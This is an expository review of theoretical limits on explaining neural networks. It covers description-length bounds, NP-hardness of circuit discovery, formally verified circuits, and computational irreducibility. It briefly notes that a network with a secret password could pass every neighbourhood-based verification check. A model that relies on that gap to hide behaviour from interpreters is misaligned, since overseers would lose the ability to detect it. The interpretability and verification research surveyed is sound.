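Many systems' outputs change only gradually as their inputs change. Rao considers functions of d numbers, each between 0 and 1, whose outputs for any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between those inputs. An interpreter can explain any such function by dividing the space of inputs into small boxes and recording the output at the centre of each box. With m boxes along each side, no input is further than √d/(2m) from the centre of its box, so the error is at most L√d/(2m). To keep the error within δ, m must be at least L√d/(2δ), and the interpreter must record m^d values.

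Suppose L is 1 and the permitted error δ is 0.1. A function of two numbers needs 8 boxes along each side, or 64 values. A function of ten numbers needs 16 along each side, or about a trillion values, and a function of a hundred numbers needs about 10^170. For a fixed number of inputs d, Rao puts the length at roughly (L/δ)^d × log(L/δ) bits, and gives this as the reason systems with many inputs are so hard to explain.

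The box method always works, so the length of the explanation it produces is an upper limit, and a particular function may need a far shorter one. For example, the average of a hundred numbers is a smooth function, and "take the average" explains it completely. Rao also offers a lower bound, but solving it for length gives only about d × log2(L/δ) bits, which is 332 bits for the function of a hundred numbers. Even that bound cannot hold for every smooth function, because a function that always returns 0 is smooth and needs hardly any explanation.

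Some smooth functions need explanations of exponential length. One example is a function with a small bump in each box, where a coin toss decides whether the bump points up or down. An explanation whose error is smaller than the height of a bump reveals every toss, so it needs about one bit for each box. An interpreter of a trained network doesn't know whether it is more like the average or the bumps, and can't tell from the number of inputs.

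Rao also proves more hopeful results. Real data usually fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. If inputs made up of 1,000 numbers all lie close to a surface with 10 dimensions, the exponent in the bound is 10 instead of 1,000. An explanation that only has to hold near one input can be shorter still. If the output barely changes within that neighbourhood, a single number is enough. Rao extends this to larger neighbourhoods, but the proof assumes that a program can return a different value for each part of the neighbourhood without storing those values.

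### Unrestricted capability, readable explanations and negligible error

Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. Without a limit on complexity, a system can become too complex for a person to take in, so every readable explanation of it is wrong somewhere. Rao argues that the error stops being negligible as the gap in complexity widens, but this step relies on the bound about the smallest change to a single output, which doesn't grow with the gap. The one-line explanation of the calculator with one odd answer, for example, fails only once however complex the calculator is.

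The conclusion is true of some systems, such as a random table with 2^40 entries. An explanation that is right on even three-quarters of the entries would take some 50 years to read. No law could therefore guarantee a short and accurate explanation of every conceivable system. But a random table is complex without being useful, and the proof equates complexity with capability. To apply to capable systems, it would have to show that they resemble random tables in the relevant way.

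The same gap weakens Rao's criticism of existing rules. Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. Rao suggests that this may contradict the demand for accuracy when the system is complex. But the Article requires only sufficient transparency, and a theorem about complete explanations doesn't show that this is impossible.

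Rao's practical advice is more convincing. A rule about explanations should state how long they may be, how much error they may contain, and which inputs and purposes they must cover. Lawmakers then have to choose between limiting the complexity of systems, tolerating some error, and giving up on explanations that people can follow unaided. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) applies a similar idea to research, aiming to reduce description length while measuring faithfulness separately.

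### Prediction loss plus explanation length

Rao's theorem compares an explanation with the system and leaves out what the system is for. Suzuki and Wang bring in the task. They prove that four things cannot go together: a complex environment, good performance, a short explanation, and complete faithfulness, in their strict sense that a fixed program can recover the system's output probabilities from the explanation. Their inequality, with lengths in bits, is:

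−log2 Q(y | x) + |e| + small terms ≥ C(y | x)

Here x is the input and y is the correct output. Q(y | x) is the probability the system gives to y, and |e| is the length of a completely faithful explanation of the system's probabilities for that input. C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. The first term is the prediction loss, which is zero if the system is certain of y and 3 bits if it gives y a probability of 1/8. The small terms are a constant and twice the logarithm of |e|.

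The proof uses the explanation as part of a code for the output. Suppose a sender and a receiver both know x, and the sender wants to tell the receiver y.

1. The sender transmits the explanation. The receiver runs the fixed program on it and recovers the system's probability for every possible output.
2. Both of them lay the possible outputs end to end on a line from 0 to 1, giving each output a stretch as long as its probability.
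3. The sender transmits enough binary digits to single out a point inside the stretch for y. A stretch of length 1/8 takes about 3 digits, and in general the number is close to −log2 Q(y | x).
4. The receiver checks which stretch contains the point, and reads off y.

The whole message, together with fixed decoding instructions, is a program that produces y from x, so it can't be shorter than C(y | x), which gives the inequality. The logarithm in the small terms comes from marking where the explanation ends. Coding outputs as points on a line is a standard technique. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* describes a version, the Shannon–Fano code, that uses at most one digit more than the ideal length.

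If the correct output of a task is a new run of a million fair coin tosses each time, no system can do better than give every run the same probability, 2^(−1,000,000), for a loss of a million bits. A typical run also has a complexity of about a million bits. The loss alone satisfies the inequality, and the complete explanation is a single line, "each symbol is a fair coin toss."

Now suppose the correct output is always the same recorded run of a million coin tosses. A perfect system gives this run a probability of 1, so its loss is zero. The complexity is still about a million bits, and the explanation has to contain the whole run in some form. A system that has learned the first 600,000 tosses and guesses the rest has a loss of 400,000 bits and needs an explanation of about 600,000 bits.

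### How much the inequality requires

For fresh coin tosses, the prediction loss accounts for the whole right-hand side of the inequality and leaves nothing for the explanation to supply. Suzuki and Wang use an example much like the recorded run, a single patternless string with an empty input, to show that this doesn't always happen. They acknowledge that it would if the inequality used the entropy of the correct outputs instead of their complexity, because no system's average loss can be lower than the entropy. The explanation therefore has to be long only if the outputs are, on average, more complex than their entropy.

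The two measures can be very different. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) gives the example of a source that only ever sends one of two messages. It has at most one bit of entropy, but each message can be as complex as anyone likes. There is a limit to the difference, however. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) includes a theorem that, for any computable probabilities P and up to a constant,

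entropy of P ≤ average complexity of the outputs ≤ entropy of P + C(P)

where C(P) is the length of the shortest program for the probabilities themselves. The inequality therefore never requires an explanation much longer than an exact description of the task. In the example of the recorded run, that description is itself a million bits long, because it has to include the run. The example proves that a system which has memorised a patternless string needs an explanation containing the string. It offers no evidence that translation or programming is a task of this kind.

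An exact description of the task can also be far longer than the explanation of a good system. Suzuki and Wang prove this by starting from a simple set of probabilities and making one output, a long patternless string, very slightly more likely and another output very slightly less likely. Anyone with a program for the altered probabilities could find the string by checking which output had become more likely, so the program must be about as long as a description of the string itself. Yet a system that uses the original probabilities predicts almost perfectly, and its explanation is short. Suzuki and Wang present this as a reason to measure the complexity of outputs rather than of probabilities. It also means that a system can perform almost perfectly in a very complex environment and still have a short, complete explanation, as long as the complexity lies in details that hardly ever affect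 the result.

The length of the output also limits how long the inequality can require an explanation to be. A program can always produce y by quoting it, so C(y | x) is never more than a constant above the length of y. For a system that approves or refuses loans, the output is one bit, so the inequality sets almost no minimum length for the explanation. For the language model in the earlier example, an answer that filled all 8,000 tokens would be about 133,000 bits long. A person could read an explanation of that length in 17 minutes, and it would be about 200,000 times shorter than the weights of the small network. Suzuki and Wang point out that an explanation of the whole system must be at least about as long as the explanation for any single input. But this raises the minimum only to that of the hardest single input, not to the sum of the minimums for all inputs.

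Putting many questions into one input gives a stronger result. Suppose a system can give the ten-digit phone numbers of a million people, and the numbers follow no pattern. Each number contains about 33 bits. If a user asks for all of them in a single input, the correct output has a complexity of about 33 million bits. A complete explanation of a system that gets them all right has to be that long, because it must in effect contain every number. On the earlier estimate, a network with 7 billion parameters holds about 14 billion bits of facts. To the extent that those facts have no shorter description, a complete explanation of the network would take three and a half years to read.

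This is a good argument that complete explanations of language models must be long, and it doesn't depend on any unusual example. It is weaker as an argument that the models are hard to understand, because an interpreter can learn how a network looks up a phone number without learning a million phone numbers.

Suzuki and Wang propose a different extension, which counts the numbers inside the network as part of its output so that the theorem also applies to explanations of its inner workings. This makes the output much longer, since a single layer of the size in the earlier example adds about 65,500 bits for every token. But the network computes those numbers from its weights and the text, so they can be no more complex than the network and the text together. They may be much simpler, and an interpreter studies the network partly to find that out. The outside world also provides no correct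 set of internal numbers, so the prediction loss can only be measured against the network's own behaviour. The inequality then comes close to Rao's theorem that a text sufficient to reproduce everything a system does cannot be shorter than the shortest program that does it.

Suzuki and Wang's result applies to real systems only if the correct outputs of real tasks are complex in the required sense. They accept that nobody can realistically compute this complexity. They believe the outputs are complex because no program generated text well until large language models arrived, which suggests that no short program can. They call this a hypothesis and expect the development of AI to confirm it. They leave incomplete explanations to future work, and recommend that researchers explain the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use.

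### Whether the valuable part is the unexplainable part

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, takes a more radical position on large language models (LLMs). The argument relies on expert systems, the leading approach to AI in the 1980s. Engineers interviewed specialists, wrote down their knowledge as if-then rules, and had a computer apply the rules. Cheng argues by contradiction:

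1. Suppose that somebody could explain a language model fully.
2. The explanation would be a set of human-readable rules that describes the model's behaviour on every input.
3. Such a set of rules would be equivalent to an expert system.
4. Experience has shown that expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. The rules therefore cannot cover everything the language model does, which contradicts the supposition.

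Cheng concludes that expert systems had already achieved the explainable part of a language model, and that the valuable part is exactly what the rules in such systems cannot capture. Cheng calls this conclusion stronger than Rao's, which concerns only a trade-off.

The argument uses "expert system" in two senses. Step 3 is plausible if the term covers every possible set of readable rules. But the evidence for step 4 comes from systems that engineers built from what specialists could put into words, and the failure of those systems doesn't show that every other set of rules would fail. A complete set of readable rules extracted from a language model would be an expert system as capable as the model, and none of the historical systems was like that. The model's weights and code are already a complete but unreadable set of rules, and the dispute is over whether a readable equivalent exists.

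Even if the contradiction held, the conclusion would not follow, because the contradiction would show only that a language model has some ability that no readable set of rules captures. Rules might still capture other valuable abilities, and some of what they miss might have no value. For example, a network that has memorised random strings contains a great deal that no short rule describes, and none of it is useful. In the toy network that finds the largest number in a list, researchers managed to explain the useful part, and the leftover errors had no structure they could find.

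Cheng argues against two other ways to get a full explanation. The first is to have a language model explain itself, which Cheng says is impossible because Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a sufficiently complex formal system from fully describing itself. But Gödel's theorem is about which statements of arithmetic a consistent formal system can prove. It doesn't stop a program from containing a complete description of itself, and programmers routinely write short programs that print their own source code. The second is to have a larger system explain a smaller one, and Cheng objects that somebody would then have to explain the larger system. That follows only if people must understand the larger system before they can check its work.

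Cheng gives a deeper reason for the supposed limit, a mismatch between discrete human concepts and continuous systems. On this view, a description in words can get ever closer to a network without fully capturing it, like a mosaic copy of an oil painting. But a network in a computer is also discrete, because its weights are a finite list of bits. People also describe continuous things exactly with finite formulas, such as the equation of a circle. The practical difficulty is still how long the description needs to be.

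In the same paper, Cheng accepts that partial and local interpretability work is valuable because it can narrow the most dangerous blind spots. This fits a more modest claim, that no set of rules short enough for people to use captures everything a language model does. The history of expert systems is reasonable evidence for that claim, and of the same kind that Suzuki and Wang rely on. Specialists and engineers tried for years to write down what experts know, but the rules they could state were not enough. That history is much less informative about longer sets of rules. A rulebook of a billion bits would be 28 times shorter than the small network's weights, but far longer than anything engineers could have compiled by interviewing specialists.

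## The case that finding an explanation takes too much computation

Even if a network has a short explanation, finding it can take a long search. Complexity theory, a branch of computer science, studies how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Researchers have applied it to the questions interpreters ask about neural networks, and for many of those questions, no known method is fast on every network.

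### What NP-hard means

In an example from Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a Meta employee has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Mathematicians call such a group a clique. Checking a proposed group is easy, because a computer only has to look up 44,850 pairs of users. Finding one is much harder, and nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every set of 300 users.

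In complexity theory, a method counts as fast if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that have a fast method. The class NP contains those where a fast method can check the evidence for a "yes", such as a list of 300 names. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The clique problem and tens of thousands of others are NP-complete, so either all of them have fast methods or none does.

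Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast method, which they write as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the probability at 96% in November. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture that a standard NP-complete problem needs exponentially many steps. So an NP-hard problem may have a method that is much faster than exhaustive search but not fast in the technical sense. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, point out that even a proof that P = NP might not supply a method quick enough to use. The hardness results below all depend on P ≠ NP or on similar conjectures.

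### The smallest circuit in a network of 40 components

Suppose a network has 40 components, which might be neurons or larger blocks, and labels a photograph "cat". An interpreter wants to find the smallest set of components that still gives "cat" when all the others are switched off. A set that gives the same output on its own is called a sufficient circuit.

Each of the 40 components is either in the set or out of it, so there are 2^40 sets, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that tests a million sets a second would need 13 days to try them all. With 60 components, it would need 36,500 years.

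Starting with the smallest sets helps if the answer is small. Only 760,099 of the trillion sets have five components or fewer, and the computer checks those in under a second. But a network of a million components has about 8 × 10^27 sets of exactly five, which would take the same computer about 260 trillion years to check.

A cleverer method might avoid most of this work, so counting sets proves nothing about how hard the problem is. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, proved that the problem is NP-hard by converting the clique problem into it. To find out whether a social network contains k mutual friends, build a neural network as follows:

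1. It has one input neuron, one neuron for each person, one for each friendship and one output neuron, arranged in four layers.
2. The input neuron activates every person's neuron. A friendship's neuron becomes active only if both of its people are active.
3. The output neuron becomes active only if at least k(k − 1)/2 friendships are active, which is the number of pairs among k people.
4. A circuit that preserves the output therefore needs k(k − 1)/2 friendships and everyone who takes part in them. It can manage with only k people if those k are all friends with one another, and not otherwise.

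The neural network has a sufficient circuit of k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons exactly when the social network has a clique of k people, all friends with one another. The circuit has 8 neurons for a clique of three and 45,152 for a clique of 300. A fast method for finding the smallest sufficient circuit in every neural network would therefore give a fast way to solve the clique problem and every other problem in NP.

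### Which questions about circuits are hard

Checking a sufficient circuit for one photograph is easy, since the interpreter only has to run it once. Checking that a circuit matches the network on every possible input can take far more work, because a network with 100 yes-or-no inputs has about 10^30 possible combinations of them. A single mismatch refutes a proposed circuit, but there may be no short proof that a correct circuit matches the network everywhere. This puts the problem in coNP, the class of problems where evidence for a "no" answer can be checked quickly.

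To find a circuit that works on every input, the interpreter has to search through circuits and, for each one, rule out every possible mismatch. Such problems belong to a class called Σ2. Researchers believe that the hardest of them would stay hard even with a machine that instantly answered any NP question. They believe that the hardest problems in #P, a class of problems about counting solutions, are harder still.

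Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, classified a range of such questions by how hard they are for a computer to answer. They studied multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer of neurons feeds the next. Language models contain blocks of this kind.

| What the interpreter asks for | For given inputs | For every possible input |
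|---|---|---|
| A sufficient circuit below a given size | NP-complete | Σ2-complete |
| The number of such circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| A small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set of neurons that carries over another input's output when their activity is copied across | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set of neurons that overlaps every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
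| Whether the output survives the loss of any k neurons from a given group | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| A sufficient circuit of any size with one neuron known to be essential | fast | unknown |
| Neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | fast | unknown |

A problem that is hard in general can be manageable when some quantity k is small. It is fixed-parameter tractable if the number of steps is at most some function of k, however steep, multiplied by a fixed power of the problem's size. For example, to answer the question about losing neurons from a given group of 20, the interpreter needs at most 2^20 test runs, about a million, whether the network has a thousand neurons or a billion.

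Searching for small circuits doesn't seem to work like this. Trying every set of k neurons takes about n^k tests, so the larger the circuit, the faster the number of tests grows with the size of the network. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the search for a sufficient circuit is not fixed-parameter tractable, assuming a standard conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP. That holds even if the network has few layers, few inputs and outputs and small weights, and the circuit is itself small, shallow and narrow. They didn't also limit the width of the whole network, because a network that is both shallow and narrow is small. For the other hard questions in the table, a shallow network and a small circuit don't help either. The Exponential Time Hypothesis used to be one of the main reasons to believe the stronger conjecture, so these results are now somewhat less secure than the NP-hardness results.

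An interpreter might settle for a circuit that is nearly the smallest. But for some problems, finding even an approximate answer is NP-hard, which is known as hardness of approximation. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Shtetl-Optimized* that this implies that, for a range of optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than one standard approximation technique is NP-hard.

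Adolfi and colleagues proved that no fast method is guaranteed to find a circuit within, say, 10 neurons of the minimum size. If one existed, it could be run on 11 copies of a hard network joined together. It would include at most 10 unnecessary neurons across the 11 copies, so it would find a minimum circuit for at least one copy, which contradicts the hardness of the original problem. They also ruled out fast methods that can get arbitrarily close to the minimum in percentage terms. These proofs don't rule out a fast method that always finds a circuit at most twice the minimum size, which would be good enough for many purposes.

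Finding a circuit with at least one essential component takes little computation. Suppose the output is right with none of the 40 components removed and wrong with all of them removed. An interpreter can list the components in any order, remove the first 20 and test the output. If it is still right, the interpreter tries removing the first 30, and otherwise the first 10. Halving the range this way takes about six tests to find a point where the circuit works but removing the next component breaks it. A network of a million components needs only about 20 tests. However, the method guarantees only that this one component matters, and the rest of the circuit may be full of components that do nothing.

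### Simple models and combinations of them

Explanations can also be about a system's inputs instead of its internal parts. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) uses questions about inputs to test the common belief that decision trees and linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks. A linear model adds up points for each feature of an input and compares the total with a threshold.

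One way to explain a decision is to find the smallest change to the input that would reverse it. For a decision tree that approves or refuses loans, an interpreter can check every end point with the opposite decision and count how many answers on the form would have to change to reach it. For a linear model, the interpreter only needs to change the features that move the total furthest towards the threshold. Both methods are fast, but for neural networks the problem is NP-complete.

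Another question is which facts form the smallest set that settles the decision, whatever the other facts are. Answering it is easy for linear models, NP-complete for decision trees and Σ2-complete for neural networks. Counting how many ways of completing a half-filled form lead to approval is easy for trees and #P-complete for the other two. So neural networks are never easier than the simpler models, while whether trees or linear models are easier depends on the question. Barceló and colleagues also found a question that is harder for deep networks than for shallow ones, although Adolfi and colleagues later proved that finding a small set of decisive facts is NP-hard even with only one hidden layer. Barceló and colleagues did not claim that interpretability should be defined by how much computation such questions take. A computer can easily query a decision tree with a million branches,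 even though the tree is far too large for a person to read.

Simple models can become hard to explain when combined. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) shows that in an ensemble, where several models vote, two linear models are enough to make finding the smallest change that reverses a decision NP-hard. For example, suppose one model votes yes if an applicant's points total at least 1,000, the other votes yes if they total at most 1,000, and approval requires both votes. Approval is then possible only if some combination of features totals exactly 1,000. Deciding whether a list of numbers has a subset with a given total is a classic NP-complete problem. This problem is hard only when the numbers have many digits, because for small numbers a computer can keep a table of every total it can reach. The two-model result is therefore less of a concern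 for systems that store their weights in a few bits.

Using fewer decision trees makes an ensemble's explanations easier to compute, but making its members smaller doesn't in general. An interpreter can take each combination of one end point per tree and check whether any input reaches all of them. Three trees with 100 end points each give a million combinations, whereas a hundred trees with 8 end points each give about 2 × 10^90. For four of the five kinds of explanation that Bassan and colleagues considered, the work is manageable for a small, fixed number of trees. Finding the fifth, the smallest set of decisive facts, is NP-hard even for one tree. They advise using a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones.

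### Proving that a detail is unnecessary

An interpreter who leaves a detail out of a model needs to know that no case depends on it. In *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) studied this problem for the inputs of a fixed system. One example is a program that recognises handwritten digits from 16 blocks of an image, each with one of four values. On 510 test images, 11 of the blocks were enough to reproduce every prediction. Across all 4^16 (about 4.3 billion) possible images, the minimum was 15. For each of the four extra blocks, Simas found two images that match in those 11 blocks but get different predictions. Someone who relied on the tests would have wrongly concluded that the program was needlessly complicated.

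Simas proved that checking whether a single input is removable is coNP-complete when the auditor has only a compact program that computes the system's decisions. If some combinations of inputs never occur, the auditor may also have to choose which inputs to remove. When two sensors always agree, for example, either can be removed, but not both. Choosing a small enough set of inputs to keep is then Σ2-complete. Adding an input that is already available may need no proof, so a cautious interpreter's model tends to accumulate detail.

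The digit program's structure meant that auditing it took much less computation. It is a decision tree, and each end point covers a whole box of possible images, so the auditor could compare boxes instead of going through billions of images. An auditor who knows how a system is organised can often avoid the worst case. A trained neural network comes with no description of its organisation, and producing one is the interpreter's job.

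### Trained networks may be easier

NP-hardness means that no fast method works on every network. The networks in the proofs are built to encode puzzles, and there is little reason to think that training produces networks like these. Many NP-complete problems also have methods that work reasonably well in practice. Adolfi and colleagues point out that an interpreter can translate the NP-complete questions in the table into satisfiability, the problem of making a logical formula true, and use the good software that exists for it.

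They accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but think the evidence so far is against it. Existing methods often disagree about which circuit is responsible for a behaviour, and often find circuits that fail outside the examples used to find them. This is a reason to be cautious about the methods, but weak evidence that the underlying problem is hard. Methods would also disagree if a network had many different sufficient circuits, and in that case finding one would be easy. The interpreter would instead have to decide which of the competing explanations to believe.

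An interpreter also doesn't usually need the smallest circuit. If the smallest has 45 neurons, one with 50 is probably just as useful. This reply works when a quick search finds a small circuit. But if the search returns 5,000 neurons and the interpreter can handle only 50, the interpreter can't tell whether to keep looking, because deciding whether a circuit of 50 exists is the same NP-complete problem. Even with a list of 50 neurons, someone still has to work out what they compute.

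The theory can also make a problem look easier than it is. A method that needs n² tests counts as fast, but on a network of a million components it needs a trillion tests, about as many as the exhaustive search needed for 40 components.

### Certified circuits on small networks

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoided the worst case by accepting a weaker kind of minimality and a limited range of inputs. In exchange, their method gives a guarantee that testing cannot. It relies on a verifier, a program that tries to prove statements about everything a network can do within a given range of inputs. The method works as follows:

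1. Choose some images, a small distance around each one, and the largest difference in output that is acceptable. The circuit has to match the network on every image within that distance, including the infinitely many that nobody has tested.
2. Start with the whole network as the circuit, and pick one component to remove.
3. Place the full network and the reduced circuit side by side, feed both the same input, and treat the pair as one larger network.
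4. Ask the verifier whether the two outputs can ever differ by more than the limit. If it proves that they can't, remove the component for good. Otherwise keep it.
5. Go on to the next component until each has had its turn.

Hadad and colleagues ran this procedure on small image classifiers that researchers commonly use to test verifiers. The components were single neurons for the handwritten-digit task and filters (groups of neurons that detect one visual pattern) for the others. For comparison, they also ran the procedure with ordinary tests on sample images in place of the verifier. The table gives averages over 100 runs, and its last column gives the share of circuits from ordinary testing that matched the network throughout the chosen range.

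| Task | Time with tests | Time with verifier | Components with tests | Components with verifier | Tested circuits that held up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 0.23 s | 50 min | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.31 s | 10 min | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.11 s | 17 min | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% |
| Taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet) | 0.01 s | 3 min | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% |

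All the verified circuits passed the check and were at most about a quarter larger, but finding them took roughly 2,000 to 18,000 times longer. A further experiment let the missing components' activity take any value within the range, instead of setting it to zero, and took up to 90 minutes per circuit.

A search that removes components one at a time can stop too early. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network with inputs x1 and x2, whose output is 1 if an odd number of its components are active and 0 otherwise. One component copies x2 and two others both copy x1. The circuit made of these three outputs x2, because the two copies of x1 cancel out. Removing any one of the three changes the output, so the search stops there, although the component that copies x2 would be enough on its own. Hadad and colleagues identify conditions under which adding components to a working circuit can never break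 it, and prove that the search then can't stop early in this way. It may still miss a smaller circuit made of different components.

To check how close a circuit is to the smallest possible, they look for small groups of components from which every working circuit needs at least one. Suppose that every working circuit needs component a, at least one of b and c, and at least one of b and d. No working circuit can then have fewer than two components, so if a and b are enough, they form the smallest circuit. The fewest components that meet all such requirements set a lower limit on circuit size. Finding that limit is itself NP-complete, but existing software often does it quickly. In some of the runs, the circuit from the one-at-a-time search was exactly as small as the limit, which proves that no smaller circuit exists for that network, even though the general problem is NP-hard.

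These guarantees cover only small neighbourhoods around chosen images. A network with a secret password, like the one in the earlier example, could pass every check if no neighbourhood includes the password. Hadad and colleagues also note that verifiers are still of limited use on the most advanced networks. Each removal requires a proof about two copies of the network at once, so the method works only on networks for which verifiers can produce such proofs.

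## The case that a complex system can be predicted only by running it

An interpreter who can't find a short explanation of a system can usually still run it and watch. The physicist Stephen Wolfram argues that for many systems, no way of predicting them is much faster. An astronomer can calculate where the Earth will be in a thousand years without working through every day in between. A system that allows such a shortcut is computationally reducible. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he calls a system computationally irreducible if predicting it takes "almost as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself". This holds even for an observer who knows the rules and the exact starting state. In chaos theory, by contrast, predictions fail because nobody knows the starting state exactly.

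### Two cellular automata

Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata, the rows of 0s and 1s that Crutchfield also studied. Write a for a cell's left neighbour, b for the cell itself and c for its right neighbour. The cell's next value is 1 if the sum below is odd and 0 if it is even:

- Rule 90: a + c
- Rule 30: a + b + c + bc

Starting from a single 1 in a row of 0s, the two rules produce these patterns:

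| Row | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 101 | 111 |
| 2 | 10001 | 11001 |
| 3 | 1010101 | 1101111 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |

Rule 90 has a shortcut because every other cell in row n corresponds to an entry in row n of Pascal's triangle, the binomial coefficients C(n, 0), C(n, 1) and so on, with 1 for an odd entry and 0 for an even one. The cells in between are all 0. By Lucas' theorem, C(n, k) is odd exactly when n, written in binary, has a 1 wherever k has one. For example, 1,000 in binary is 1111101000. C(1000, 8) is odd because 8 in binary is 1000, and its only 1 lines up with a 1. C(1000, 4) is even because 4 in binary is 100, and its only 1 lines up with a 0. Working out the first thousand rows cell by cell takes about a million updates, whereas this test compares ten pairs of digits. Reaching the millionth row takes about a trillion updates, whereas the test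 compares twenty pairs.

Nobody knows a shortcut like this for rule 30. Natal and Al-saadi (2024) point out in *Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition* that without the term bc, rule 30 would be rule 150, which has a shortcut about as fast as rule 90's. They also describe a small speed-up that works for every one-dimensional automaton. A program builds a table that gives a cell's value k rows later from the 2k + 1 cells centred on it, then uses the table to jump k rows at a time. The table quadruples in size with every extra row skipped, so long jumps soon become impractical. The best choice of k reduces the work for n rows from about n² to about n²/log n. A table for jumping 27 rows at a time has 2^55 entries and takes up 4.5 petabytes. Natal and Al-saadi estimate that a program using it would need about 60 years to overtake an ordinary, well-optimised one.

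Parts of rule 30's pattern do have shortcuts. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (Nersissian, 2026) gives formulas for cells at a fixed distance from the right-hand edge. On the eighth diagonal in from that edge, three tests on binary digits, much like the one for rule 90, give the cell in any row. The centre column, directly below the starting cell, is harder because it gets further from the edges with each row, and the diagonals it crosses take longer and longer to repeat. The 54th repeats only after 4,194,304 rows, according to *Rule 30*, a page by the amateur project Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler.

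### What is proved about irreducibility

In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), Wolfram offered prizes for answers to three questions about rule 30's centre column: whether it ever starts to repeat, whether 0 and 1 occur equally often in the long run, and whether computing its nth cell takes at least about n steps. He reported that the column does not become periodic in the first billion steps. All three questions were still open in October 2026, according to *Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler*.

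*Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) rules out the simplest kind of repetition, in which the column settles permanently on one value, but it does not rule out any longer cycle. Rule 90, by contrast, can settle on one value. If it starts with one 1 on each side of an empty centre, the two halves of the pattern mirror each other and cancel in the middle, so the centre stays 0 forever.

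The third prize question is the closest to irreducibility, but even a proof that computing the nth centre cell takes at least n steps would fall well short of Wolfram's definition. Running rule 30 for a million rows takes about a trillion updates, while such a proof would still allow a method that finds the millionth centre cell in only a million steps. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026), which also looks for formulas for rule 30's diagonals, gives no lower bound on the work needed to compute a given centre cell.

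Mathematicians have proved that some systems are irreducible in a broader sense. The time hierarchy theorem shows that a computer can solve some problems within a given time but not in much less. The Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton, can carry out any computation from a suitable starting pattern. A method that could predict its later states much faster than running it, from every starting pattern, would therefore speed up every computation, which the theorem rules out. Like the hardness results for circuits, this result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that rule 30's centre column or any particular neural network is irreducible.

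Wolfram bases his case partly on pictures of such systems, which make a shortcut look implausible. He also relies on the Principle of Computational Equivalence, which *A New Kind of Science: A 15-Year View* (2018) presents as one of the book's big ideas. According to this principle, almost every process that isn't obviously simple can perform computations as sophisticated as any other. If so, an observer's brain or computer has no general advantage over the system it is trying to predict. The principle is a conjecture, and although nobody has found a shortcut for rule 30 in forty years of study, that is evidence of irreducibility, not a proof.

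### Park's argument for running the agent

In 2022 Peter Park, who came to AI safety from biology and economics, used irreducibility to argue that research on the internals of AI systems had limited value. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Large neural networks resemble living things more than engineered machines, because a simple process, training or evolution, has given them an intricate structure that nobody designed.
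2. Ecologists have argued that ecosystems are computationally irreducible. Nobody can list in advance which features of the environment will matter, a great many parts interact, and new kinds of state keep appearing.
3. An advanced AI agent acting in the world probably has the same properties.
4. The most efficient way to predict such an agent is therefore usually to run it in the environment in question. Data about its internals offer no general shortcut.

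Park accepted that coarse-grained models, which leave out most of a system's detail, can make reliable predictions about irreducible systems, but only about a few things. For example, evolutionary theory predicts that most sexually reproducing species have about as many male as female offspring, but it makes no prediction that precise about most other traits. Park concluded that working out an advanced network's circuits was unlikely to produce a dependable safety plan in the time available. Park thought researchers would do better to make experiments less dangerous, as high-security laboratories do with viruses, and to limit what an agent can do.

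Park cited the Human Brain Project, a European attempt to simulate a brain in detail, as a warning. Park said it had cost $1.6 billion and made only marginal progress towards a causally accurate model. This is weak evidence for irreducibility, because critics at the time called the simulation premature, and a project can also fail because of poor management or missing data. An interpreter of a neural network can read every weight, record all the internal activity and repeat an experiment exactly, none of which is possible with a living brain. Park expected these advantages to speed up progress only moderately, because they don't remove irreducibility. But the irreducibility of an AI agent in its environment is a conjecture, and researchers have not proved even that rule 30 is irreducible.

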